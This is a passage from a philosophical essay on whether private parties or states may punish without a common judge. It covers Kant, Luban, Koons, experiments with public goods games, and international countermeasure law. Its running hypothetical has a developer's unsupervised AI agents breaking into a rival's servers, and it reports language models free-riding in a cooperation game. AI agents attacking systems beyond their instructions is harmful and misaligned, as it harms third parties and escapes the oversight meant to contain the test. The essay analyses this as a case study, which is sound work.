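Mendlow's own argument is against Husak, who holds that the state may punish crime as one more wronged party, since crimes wrong the whole community. In Mendlow's example, you deliberately run another driver off the road, she breaks her arm, and her car knocks down my mailbox. I may hold you to account for the mailbox, but it doesn't follow that I may punish you for breaking her arm, even though the same act wronged us both. Likewise, a community may punish a murderer for spreading fear, but this does not explain its right to punish him for the murder.

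Husak argues against a state monopoly on punishment by pointing out that employers, schools and sports leagues punish people too. Mendlow accepts these examples and looks for a kind of punishment that only the state may impose. Ranking punishments by severity seems hopeless, so he asks whether a sanction intrudes on something that a moral right normally protects. Fines and imprisonment do, but shunning someone or boycotting their business does not, because nobody has a general right to have others spend time with them or buy from them. Mendlow conjectures that, in a functioning society, only the state may impose punishments that intrude on rights.

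Mendlow tests this against two apparent exceptions. Sports leagues fine their players, but players who freely join a league consent to its rules, so a fine under those rules does not intrude on their rights, just as a tackle in rugby is not an assault. Parents confine their children and take away their toys, but Mendlow suggests that children's rights may be narrower against their parents than against strangers. He would accept parents as a special exception if necessary.

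The test gives clearer answers about B's options than most theories do. B may denounce A and refuse to renew its contract. It may suspend A for 30 days if A accepted that penalty in the terms of service. It may not keep money that A has prepaid unless the contract allows it, and it may not disable A's systems on A's own machines as a punishment. Mendlow lets private people use even extreme force against a substantial and imminent harm, so B could still be justified in disabling those systems as defence during an attack.

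But because Mendlow sets severity aside, his test offers little guidance on powerful suppliers. If A depends on B's computing services and has no alternative, losing them could ruin A, while a small fine would do it little harm. Yet the test allows B to cut A off, while only the state may fine it. Mendlow notes that refusing to deal with someone can be wrong because it is unfair or mean-spirited, which gives A a moral complaint but not a right to the service. He also says he has only described the state's monopoly, not justified it, and he takes no position on what people may do where there is no functioning state.

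### Equal sovereigns and punitive war

In section 57, Kant argues that independent states cannot wage punitive war against each other, because punishment requires a superior and a subject, and no state is another's superior. Locke's argument from the punishment of foreigners does not rebut this, since it concerns individuals who come within a state's power, not relations between equal states.

David Luban (2011), in *War as Punishment*, agrees that war is not a legitimate way to punish but rejects the argument from equal sovereignty. He objects instead that punitive war makes the injured party the judge, that this party is likely to take revenge, and that revenge ignores the proportion that just retribution requires. He adds that war punishes the wrong people and uses the wrong methods.

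*Luban on war as punishment* (Pomona College, 2014) sets out Luban's distinction between retribution and revenge. Revenge comes from the anger of the injured, while retribution rests on an impartial judgement of how serious the wrong was, how it damaged the victim, including their self-respect, and how much punishment is needed to reassert that the victim matters as much as the wrongdoer. An impartial punisher could in principle remove Luban's worry about bias, but not Kant's objection, because an impartial state is still only the equal of the state it punishes.

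Koons (2026), in *The Justice of Punitive Wars*, replies that Luban's argument would rule out too much. If injured parties always judged vengefully and could never punish in proportion, no state could justly punish traitors who attack it. Koons adds that states can respond to injury with restraint, as a person of good character can be angry and still ask what response is fair. This is a fair reply to Luban, but it doesn't answer Kant's argument, since a state's courts have authority over a traitor but not over a foreign state.

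Koons admits that impartiality about one's own injuries is extremely difficult in practice, and therefore prefers that a treaty organisation punish its member states. The organisation should be strong enough to fight, have an interest in protecting its members, and be independent of any one state's control. It would go to war to make the offender accept punitive terms afterwards, such as reparations or a new constitution. Those terms would be the punishment, not the war itself. Such an organisation comes much closer to a common judge than an injured state does. But on Ripstein's reading of Kant, an association has no real authority over members who may leave when it suits them. A treaty body would therefore need to stop members from avoiding a judgment by withdrawing after the offence.

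### Staff, users and other people who did no wrong

Luban's objection that punitive war punishes the wrong people applies whoever the judge is. In a passage that Slate (2013) quoted during the debate about striking Syria, he compares wars to floods and hurricanes and calls punitive war "collective corporal punishment". According to Pomona College's summary, he thinks such punishment would make sense only if everyone in the attacked country shared the guilt, and he finds the idea of collective guilt senseless.

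Koons argues that a group can be guilty even when none of its members is guilty of the whole wrong. His example is an imaginary country, but it works for a developer too. Suppose A's policy allows an unsupervised test of its agents only if three conditions hold, and three managers vote on each condition separately:

| Manager | The test network is sealed | The instructions forbid attacks | An alarm would sound in time | Would approve the test |
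|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No vote held |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the test goes ahead even though every manager would have rejected it. The agents then break into B's servers. One could blame the managers for following a procedure they could see was failing. Koons would answer that this is a lesser wrong than the break-in, and that the company is responsible for the rest.

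Koons says that punishing a group is not the same as punishing its members, even if it harms them. A league that bars a baseball team for stealing signs takes from the players only what they had as members of the team. A ban on A would similarly take from its engineers only the tools they used as A's staff. The comparison is less convincing if the company collapses and the engineers lose their income, which matters to them as individuals. It hardly applies to A's users. A hospital that runs its records on A's model is not part of A and had no say in the test, so a theory of group guilt does not address the harm to it.

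Sanctions on a developer are still usually easier to justify than punitive war. Few of them kill anyone, engineers can often find other jobs, and many users can switch suppliers. Koons points out that a group can suffer without its members being worse off. The Allies could have dissolved Germany after the First World War and divided its public assets among new German states. A comparable penalty might transfer A's models to another operator, which would keep the service running for users. B could not lawfully order such a transfer, but a court might be able to. A court could hear from the hospital before deciding. But innocent employees can lose their jobs because of a public fine, just as they can because of a private ban.

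### When no institution exists

The hardest case for Kant's view is a terrible wrong that no court can reach. Cajetan, a sixteenth-century theologian who defended punitive war, thought it contrary to natural reason for notorious wrongdoing to go unpunished. On Ripstein's reading, Kant also rules out any enforceable remedy for a completed wrong in the state of nature, because damages have to be paid in property and nobody there has conclusive title to any. Someone who fails to stop an attack in time may therefore neither punish the attacker nor force him to pay damages.

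B is in a better position, because its state's law secures its title to the servers. It lacks a judge to settle disputes between the two countries. B can also change its passwords without using force. But if B's courts cannot reach A and A's courts will not hear the case, then under Kant's view the break-in goes unpunished for now.

Kantians reply that people can respond to a wrong without punishing it. They may defend themselves without a judge, and Kant gives them broad freedom to do so in the state of nature. Ripstein says that someone who faces apparent aggression there may attack before checking whether the threat is real, and has no duty of moderation. Kant also allows nations to act against aggression they only anticipate. Two parties can each believe in good faith that the other attacked first, and without a court there is no further answer to who was right. This makes the permission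 to defend worryingly wide. A state that may not strike a rival's AI developer as punishment has a strong incentive to call the same strike anticipatory defence.

Kant's more distinctive reply is that people have a duty to create the missing institution. *The Postulate of Public Right* emphasises that he treats the need for a civil legal order as a basic requirement of practical reason, not as useful advice. People who cannot avoid dealing with each other may even force one another to enter such an order. Anyone who resists does wrong, because the order would secure their rights too. Ripstein says Kant concludes only that nations must bring their disputes before a court. B's government could at least offer A's government a tribunal and suspend joint projects until it agrees. The suspension would be an inducement and would have to end once the tribunal began work.

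Luban also replies that Cajetan's worry about unpunished wrongs supports international criminal law, under which a court tries the leaders who gave the orders, rather than a war against their whole country. This meets Luban's objections about bias and innocent victims, provided that someone can bring the leaders to court.

Koons offers a case that these replies do not fully answer. In it, the country of Sylvania murders every visitor from one of Freedonia's ethnic groups. Sylvania has no reason to attack again, so Freedonia cannot claim self-defence. But another country, Atlantis, hates a second Freedonian ethnic group and will murder the members now visiting Atlantis if Sylvania goes unpunished. A tribunal would act too late. By assumption, only punishing Sylvania will save them, and neither a rescue nor a direct threat to Atlantis would work. A Kantian must then either forbid the one act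 that would save them or stretch defence to include harming one state to frighten another, which is hard to distinguish from punishment. The case is artificial, since nobody could be so sure what would deter Atlantis. But when guilt is beyond honest dispute and the danger is real, an absolute ban on punishment without a judge is hard to defend.

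## Experiments on punishment among equals and by a central authority

People who accept a right to punish without a judge can still ask how often innocent parties would be punished. If any one of many parties may punish a suspect, whether the suspect is punished depends on the party most ready to believe in the suspect's guilt. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. They imagine several parties who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that affects all the others. If each party acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than would be best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

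### How errors add up

Suppose ten developers independently investigate whether A was behind a break-in, and each has a 5 per cent chance of blaming A if A is innocent. If each may punish alone, the chance that at least one will punish an innocent A is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If at least six must agree first, the chance falls to about 3 in a million.

Agreement also lets some guilty parties escape. If each developer recognises real guilt 70 per cent of the time, the six-vote rule misses about 15 per cent of the guilty. Other thresholds give different mixtures of the two errors:

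| Votes needed out of ten | Chance that an innocent A is punished | Chance that a guilty A escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 15% |

Based on these figures, four votes would be enough for most purposes. The developers could count them without a common judge, at least where only the facts are in dispute.

The arithmetic assumes that the developers make mistakes independently, but they might all read the same logs or rely on the same security firm. If all ten follow one report that wrongly blames the innocent 5 per cent of the time and misses the guilty 30 per cent of the time, the group has those same error rates however many votes the rule requires. Shared evidence makes it less dangerous to let each developer punish on its own, but it also makes voting less useful. Most real cases probably fall between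 fully independent and fully shared mistakes.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage parties from acting alone. A critical post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede the historical record does not support this principle. The figures above also do not show that waiting is always better. If a guilty A will soon attack again, a 15 per cent chance of leaving it unpunished may be worse than a small chance of punishing the wrong company.

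### Free riders and the players who fine them

In the calculation, punishers investigate calmly and never respond to one another. Economists have used the public goods game to study how people actually punish. Barrett used the same game to compare Hobbes with Locke.

Suppose four players each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or put in a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. But a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, so each player earns more by keeping the tokens and letting the others contribute. A free rider who keeps all 20 tokens while the others give everything ends up with 44, and the others get 24 each.

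Now suppose players can pay one token to fine another player three. If each of the three contributors spends three tokens on fining the free rider, the free rider drops to 17 and would have done better to contribute. The contributors drop to 21. Punishment therefore creates its own free-rider problem, because fines from two contributors are enough to make free riding a bad choice, and each contributor would rather leave the fining to the other two.

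In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people punish free riders even when they gain nothing from it. Players took part in six rounds without fines and then six with them. They changed groups after every round and knew they would never meet the same person twice, so fining a free rider could only benefit strangers. Players still paid to fine free riders, and contributions, which had fallen in the rounds without fines, rose quickly once fines were allowed.

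Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards free riders drove the punishment. This gives some support to Locke's belief that people will enforce a rule without a government, including on behalf of others. But Locke also expected people to punish too harshly, mainly because of anger. The experiment limited that danger because everyone could see what each person had contributed, and the rules fixed the cost and effect of a fine.

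Players sometimes punish high contributors as well as free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods games with students in 16 cities, in groups of four where each player had 20 tokens. Players in some cities fined only those who contributed little, while players in others fined high contributors as much as low ones. In some cities, this wiped out the benefit of allowing punishment. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the places where players quickly learned to benefit from cooperating, and Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those where many paid to hurt more generous players.

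Herrmann and his co-authors found more of this antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. A correlation across 16 groups of students cannot establish that good courts teach people to punish fairly in private. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary by Herbert Gintis that linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but gives China as a counterexample because it had relatively little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on measures of democracy. The experiment does show that giving everybody the power to punish may not strengthen a shared rule, because some people will use that power against those who follow the rule.

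Private punishment can also provoke retaliation. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players who had been fined could fine the punisher in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reported the same decline both among players who stayed together and among players who kept meeting strangers. Some of these players spent their tokens fighting each other.

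In the break-in example, A's threat to retaliate might stop B from punishing A even when everyone agrees that A is guilty. We can't tell from the resulting peace whether A deserved a ban.

Communication seems to help groups cooperate. Andrighetto and colleagues ran a similar game in which some groups could communicate and players kept the same identifiers from round to round. The groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not players could retaliate. So retaliation need not ruin cooperation, even when there is no judge, as in this experiment. Developers who want to avoid feuds might do well to start by setting up a reliable way to contact each other.

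The philosopher Francesco Guala raised a broader doubt in 2012, arguing that individuals outside laboratories rarely punish others at great loss to themselves, and that small societies mostly rely on measures that are collective or less burdensome, such as gossip, ridicule and exclusion. His claim about individuals has some support from field experiments, in which Balafoutas and Nikiforakis found that fear of retaliation deters people from punishing strangers who break everyday norms. Guala's objection makes the laboratory results a poor guide to how often people punish privately. It does less to undermine the results about feuds, because feuds may be part of the reason people punish so rarely. A large developer is also unlike a villager or a passer-by, since it may lose almost nothing by closing an account.

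### Choosing to live under sanctions

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters decided whether players could punish. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players choose. The 84 players were in seven groups of twelve and played for 30 rounds. In each round, every player joined a community with or without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into that community's fund. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which players in the community with sanctions could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either added one token to another player's earnings or took away three.

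Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) report in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* that many players at first avoided the community with sanctions, but 93 per cent chose it in the final round. Its members contributed 19.3 tokens on average and earned 51.4, while those who remained outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players chose the community with sanctions in the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw that community did not earn significantly more than the one without. The original result therefore seems sound, although the size of the effect varies between locations.

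The players who migrated chose a community in which everybody could punish everybody else and nobody reviewed the fines. They accepted private punishment under known limits, so their moves should not be read as votes for a common judge. The experimenters also shuffled the list of players each round, which made it difficult to carry a grudge against a particular person. Developers and states, however, know who imposed a sanction on them, and they usually cannot move to a community without sanctions.

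Whether people voluntarily accept sanctions also depends on how cooperative they already are. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) used an earlier game to sort players into separate groups of cooperative and non-cooperative types. When the experimenters imposed rules with heavy punishments, both types generally obeyed and contributed a lot. When the groups voted on their own rules, the non-cooperative types did not reach high levels of cooperation. This gives some reason to doubt that the AI developers most in need of restraint will agree to it.

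### A single punisher for the group

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players transfer their power to punish to one another. Peer punishment did not overcome free riding in their game, but groups that could make transfers kept cooperating. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to those who did. The result resembles the rise of Nozick's dominant agency.

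The closest experimental test of whether a punisher's appointment matters comes from Uganda. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) worked with more than 1,500 farmers from 50 associations that sell their members' crops together. The farmers already faced a real version of the game. An association can bargain for better prices if enough members sell through it, but each member may be tempted to sell to a middleman instead.

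Each session had about ten farmers. In every round, each farmer received ten coins worth 1,000 shillings in total, about half a day's wage, and secretly divided them between a private account and a common one. The experimenters doubled the money in the common account and shared it equally. Sessions followed one of three versions:

- In the first version, the farmers played six rounds without any punishment.
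- In the second, they played two rounds, after which a lottery picked one of them as monitor for the remaining four.
- In the third, they chose the monitor by secret ballot after two rounds.

A monitor could spend one coin to take three from a farmer whose contribution seemed too low. Monitors saw the amounts contributed but not who contributed them, so they could not favour friends or take revenge. They stopped contributing and received nothing from the common account, so they lost money whenever they punished and gained nothing if cooperation improved.

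Over the last four rounds, farmers without a monitor contributed about 415 shillings out of 1,000 on average. Farmers with a monitor chosen by lottery contributed about 478, and those with an elected monitor about 521. Contributions were already higher under elected monitors than under those chosen by lottery in the first round after the appointment, before any monitor had fined anyone. Farmers also raised their next contribution by more after a fine from an elected monitor (almost 100 shillings) than after a fine from one chosen by lottery (about 57).

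Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the higher contributions under elected monitors to legitimacy, by which they mean that people felt obliged to follow the monitor and accepted the monitor's right to lead. There was little evidence that elected monitors were simply better at the job. They were more often men and tended to be richer, more educated and born locally, but these traits did not predict how much farmers contributed under monitors picked by lottery. Elected monitors had not been more generous in the opening rounds, and they fined about as many people as the others did, though there was weak evidence that they expected slightly higher contributions. These findings fit the legitimacy explanation, but the ballot may also have reassured farmers that others in the group wanted the rules enforced.

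*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) compares farmers' behaviour in the game with their behaviour in their associations. When the monitor was elected, farmers who sold their coffee through their association contributed more in the game than other farmers did. The other two versions showed no clear difference between the groups. This suggests that the election reminded farmers of choosing leaders in their associations. Elections may work less well among parties that have never chosen a common leader.

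Not all later studies found an advantage for elected punishers. *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions* cites two from 2020 that found no significant difference in how groups behaved. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment promoted cooperation more effectively than punishment by a central authority, but adds that an elected authority can do better than peers. The Ugandan experiment did not include peer punishment, so it cannot show whether peers or a central authority punish more effectively.

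Part of the explanation may be how much the punisher knows. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment but does not increase cooperation* found that when players had only imperfect information about each other, giving one person all the power to punish ended the misdirected fines but did not raise contributions. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, likewise found that the success of central punishment depended on how well people could observe contributions and on how much antisocial punishment it prevented. A central body that cannot trace a cyberattack any better than B can would remove some bad punishments but might not deter many attacks.

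The punisher's incentives matter as well. *Punishment: one tool, many uses*, a review of research on punishment, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders with punishment powers improved cooperation when they received a flat fee, but not when they profited from punishing. The monitors in Uganda also had nothing to gain from punishing. This is evidence against letting competitors impose sanctions. If B sells a rival product, a ban on A may increase B's profits, and other developers will have reason to doubt that A's misconduct was the real motive.

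This evidence concerns error, feuds and acceptance, so it is relevant to Nozick's demand for reliable procedures and to Locke's list of what people lack without a government. It cannot show that anyone has a right to punish. The experimenters wrote the rules that gave players the power to fine, and the players took part under those rules, whereas the philosophical dispute is about people who never agreed to anything. People can also accept an unjust punisher or defy a just one. Kant could grant that farmers obey elected monitors more readily and still ask what authorises a monitor to fine someone who voted against the arrangement.

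None of the monitors was a common judge in the full sense, either. They heard no defence and applied no settled rule, and their decisions could not be appealed. The Ugandan experiment varied how punishers were chosen, but not whether anyone ruled on the case before the punishment.

### Language models as players

AI agents may soon have to decide for themselves whether to sanction other agents. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the 2006 experiment for language models, with groups of seven agents playing 15 rounds. The agents could not talk to each other, and the instructions did not tell them what to aim for. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Four of the nine show how widely the results varied:

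| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing the community with sanctions | Fines for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, since o1-mini's outputs often included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its earnings. The results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the community with sanctions and never free-rode, but its contributions tended to stay moderate. Most models had only five runs, and two reasoning models had only one.

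All the models preferred rewards to fines. People in the original experiment imposed 1.66 fines for every reward, while no model exceeded 0.88. Llama contributed as much as people did while punishing almost no one, which shows that a group can sometimes cooperate with little punishment even when it is available. But none of these groups included a determined cheat. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves question whether the models understood deterrence or merely favoured pleasant interactions.

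The games date from January to March 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models, so the figures should not be used to predict what current agents would do. But the set-up raises a lasting problem for voting among agents. All the agents in each group ran on the same model, and such agents are likely to share blind spots. If six of ten copies agreed that A was guilty, their agreement could be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

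## Two disputes between states: air services in 1978 and the Osirak reactor in 1981

Most international courts can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. The International Court of Justice, for example, has no authority over a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction, and many states have not. An injured state may therefore never get a ruling on its complaint, so international lawyers have worked out when it may act on its own. Two disputes illustrate the limits. In 1978 a tribunal approved an American threat to ground French flights, and in 1981 the UN Security Council condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

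### Pan Am's smaller aircraft

Under a 1946 treaty and a later exchange of notes, American airlines could fly from the West Coast of the United States to Paris via London. In February 1978 Pan Am told the French aviation authority that it would resume this service after a three-year gap. It planned to move its passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. The treaty had rules for changing aircraft in France or the United States but none for doing so in a third country. France thought Pan Am needed its permission, and the United States disagreed.

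France refused to approve the plan, but Pan Am began flying on 1 May anyway. For two days French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the aircraft at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without letting anyone off. Pan Am then suspended the flights.

On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration, in which judges appointed by the two governments would decide the dispute, and asked that Pan Am be allowed to keep flying in the meantime. It began to retaliate five days later, on 9 May, when its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered two French airlines to file their flight schedules. On 31 May the Board ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal, starting on 12 July and for as long as France kept Pan Am out.

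France accepted arbitration in principle but protested that the United States should have negotiated before taking any measures. On 11 July, the day before the ban was due to start, the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate. The United States withdrew its orders, and France let Pan Am make up to 95 flights in each direction while the case was heard.

The three arbitrators ruled in December (United Nations, *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946*, 1978). By two votes to one, they held that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the service remained continuous. They held unanimously that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did. This second finding was only advisory, because the two governments had not agreed to be bound by it.

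### Why the tribunal accepted an answer before any ruling

The tribunal started from the fact that states have no common judge unless they create one. Each state therefore "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards the others. If it believes that another state has broken an obligation, it may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that is allowed only to make the other state comply. Grounding Air France would normally have broken the 1946 treaty.

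A countermeasure has to be roughly equivalent to the wrong it answers. The tribunal considered both Pan Am's losses and those Air France would have suffered, but it also counted the principle at stake, since the United States had similar treaties with many other countries and cared about what those treaties allowed. On that basis it found that the American measures were not "clearly disproportionate", although it admitted that neither side had given it enough evidence for more than a rough estimate. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator France had chosen, joined in the answer but thought serious doubts about proportion remained. His caution seems justified, because if a principle counts as part of the injury, a state with treaties all over the world can nearly always claim to have more at stake than its opponent.

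France could point to the treaty's requirement that both sides consult each other. The tribunal replied that a duty to negotiate does not rule out countermeasures, which are meant to restore equality between the two sides and keep them talking. It recognised the danger of escalation, which also appeared in the experiments where players could fine those who had fined them. A countermeasure, it wrote, should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". It gave weight to the American offer of arbitration, and held that a state that takes countermeasures must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration.

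Once a tribunal is able to act and can order temporary protection for the injured state, that state loses its right to start countermeasures, at least to the extent that the tribunal's order could achieve the same aims. A promise to arbitrate does not by itself remove the right. The arbitrators found this regrettable but thought it might have an advantage, since states would be slower to promise arbitration if they immediately lost the right by doing so.

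The tribunal also wondered whether the United States had wanted to match one restriction with another, press for a quicker settlement or make an example of France. It doubted that the responsible officials had thought about this very carefully. The ban would have ended as soon as Pan Am could fly, so it was an inducement by the test of whether a measure stops when the other side complies. The United States may also have wanted to warn other countries.

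The award is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The tribunal approved a ban that never took effect, and the only measure the French airlines had to obey was the requirement to file schedules. The signature on the eve of the deadline suggests that the threat worked, but France had already accepted arbitration in principle in May.

### The conditions for a countermeasure

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts set up to codify international law, turned this reasoning into general rules in Articles 49 to 54 of its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

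The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) separates countermeasures from retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful conduct. A state practises retorsion when it ends voluntary aid, reduces diplomatic contact or stops trade it never promised to allow. States can refuse to deal with each other in this way without meeting any of the conditions below, which apply when a state wants to withhold something it owes.

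- **Purpose (Article 49).** The injured state may act only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to make it stop and repair the damage. It must choose measures that it can reverse, as far as possible.
- **Forbidden means (Article 50).** A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state must also leave diplomats alone and respect any procedure that the two states have agreed for settling the dispute.
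- **Proportion (Article 51).** The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights are involved.
- **Warning (Article 52).** The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice for urgent steps, such as freezing assets that the other state could move abroad within hours.
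- **Suspension and end (Articles 52 and 53).** The injured state must suspend its measures if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. It may resume them if the other state obstructs the court. Once that state has complied, the measures must end for good.

The Commission describes countermeasures as "a form of inducement, not punishment", and adds that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Under international law, then, as for Kant and Luban, one state may not punish another by war. International law also rules out punishment through peaceful countermeasures. It differs from Locke on how large the burden may be. Locke's aim of making an offence unprofitable calls for a heavier burden the more offenders escape, while Article 51 starts from the injury the victim suffered. A state could take the seriousness of a break-in into account,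 but it could hardly multiply the burden to make up for intruders whom nobody caught.

A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk. The Commission holds that a state which misjudges the facts or the law may itself be responsible for a wrong, even if it honestly believed that the other state had committed a breach. Some readers might infer otherwise from the 1978 tribunal's statement that it could assess the American measures separately from whether France had broken the treaty, but the Commission rejects that reading. On the Commission's view, if the ban had taken effect and France had then won the argument about changing aircraft, the United States would have been the wrongdoer.

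This rule gives states a strong reason to check their evidence, which partly addresses Nozick's worry about unreliable punishers. Nozick would let the target insist on better evidence first, while the Commission lets the injured state act and holds it responsible for mistakes later. That threat deters carelessness only to the extent that a tribunal is likely to hear the case, and the Commission concedes that inequality between states makes abuse more likely.

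Article 52 of the Articles gives the injured state more freedom than the tribunal did on one point. While the dispute is before a court, the state has to suspend its measures only if the wrong has also stopped, so it may continue them if its opponent is still breaking the treaty. The tribunal thought that a court's power to order temporary protection could be enough to replace those measures.

States have given up countermeasures in some areas where they have stronger institutions. Members of the World Trade Organization must get its authorisation before suspending trade concessions to a member that ignores a ruling. The European Union also requires a ruling before a sanction, and its members may not answer one another's breaches of its treaties with breaches of their own.

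Only states can take countermeasures, so in the running example B could not take one against A. B's government could, but only if A's country had itself committed a wrong, for instance by directing the break-in or by failing in a duty to prevent it. The measures could still hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. The Commission accepts that suspending a trade agreement may bankrupt some firms and says such side effects "cannot be entirely avoided".

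### States that were not injured themselves

Locke let anyone punish a wrongdoer, including people whom the wrong had not touched. The Commission had to decide whether states have a similar right to take countermeasures, for example when a government commits genocide against its own people. It found only a few cases, mostly involving Western states:

| Year | Measure | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
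| 1981 | The United States and other Western countries suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines after Poland imposed martial law | They ignored the procedures for suspension in their aviation treaties |
| 1982 | European Community members, Australia, New Zealand and Canada restricted trade with Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands | The import bans conflicted with trade rules, and other states disputed whether a security exception covered them |
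| 1986 | The United States ended landing rights for South African Airlines to oppose apartheid | The aviation treaty did not allow immediate suspension |
| 1998 | European states banned flights by Yugoslav airlines over Kosovo | Britain's treaty required a year's notice |

Britain at first meant to give Yugoslavia the year's notice, but then said that President Milosevic's record on human rights meant he had "forfeited the right of his Government" to insist on it. Britain was applying to a flight ban the forfeiture argument that Locke and Wellman use to justify punishment.

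In other cases, governments avoided claiming any such right. When the Netherlands stopped paying Surinam the aid it owed under a treaty in 1982, it argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since the treaty was made. The Commission also noted that where one state was clearly the main victim, others had acted at its request. Britain asked for the measures against Argentina, and Kuwait agreed to those against Iraq in 1990. This fits Child's view better than Locke's, because Child holds that outsiders may only exercise the victim's authority.

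The Commission concluded that states had no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures on behalf of others. Article 54 leaves the question open by preserving states' right to take "lawful measures" without specifying which measures are lawful.

State practice has grown since 2001, but governments still disagree about the law. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States, Japan and others froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held abroad, although Russia had not attacked them. Many lawyers who defend the freeze regard it as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf, but the governments have seldom justified it that way. The disagreement is more open over cyberattacks. In 2019 Estonia's president said that states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation, but the French defence ministry rejected the idea that year. Canada said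 in 2022 that it saw too little state practice to support such a right. A small country attacked by another state's AI agents therefore cannot be sure that its allies may lawfully go beyond retorsion.

### The Charter rules on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against the territory or political independence of any state. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Members must immediately report to the Council what they do in self-defence.

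Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before an attack has begun. Those who would allow it in some cases usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was instant and overwhelming and left it no other means and no time to deliberate. He added that even then its forces could do nothing unreasonable or excessive. The test requires an imminent attack, meaning one that is about to happen, so a danger that may arise in a few years does not meet it.

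### Israel's case for bombing Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and largely destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied. It had not yet started operating. Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research, while Israel believed Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iraq, unlike Israel, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

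The two sides argued about the facts in the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that its inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material in January and had found no breach of the rules. The reactor could produce about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb, only if Iraq surrounded its core with a blanket of uranium, which an inspector would see. Eklund added that, in principle, Israel had attacked the inspection system as well as the reactor.

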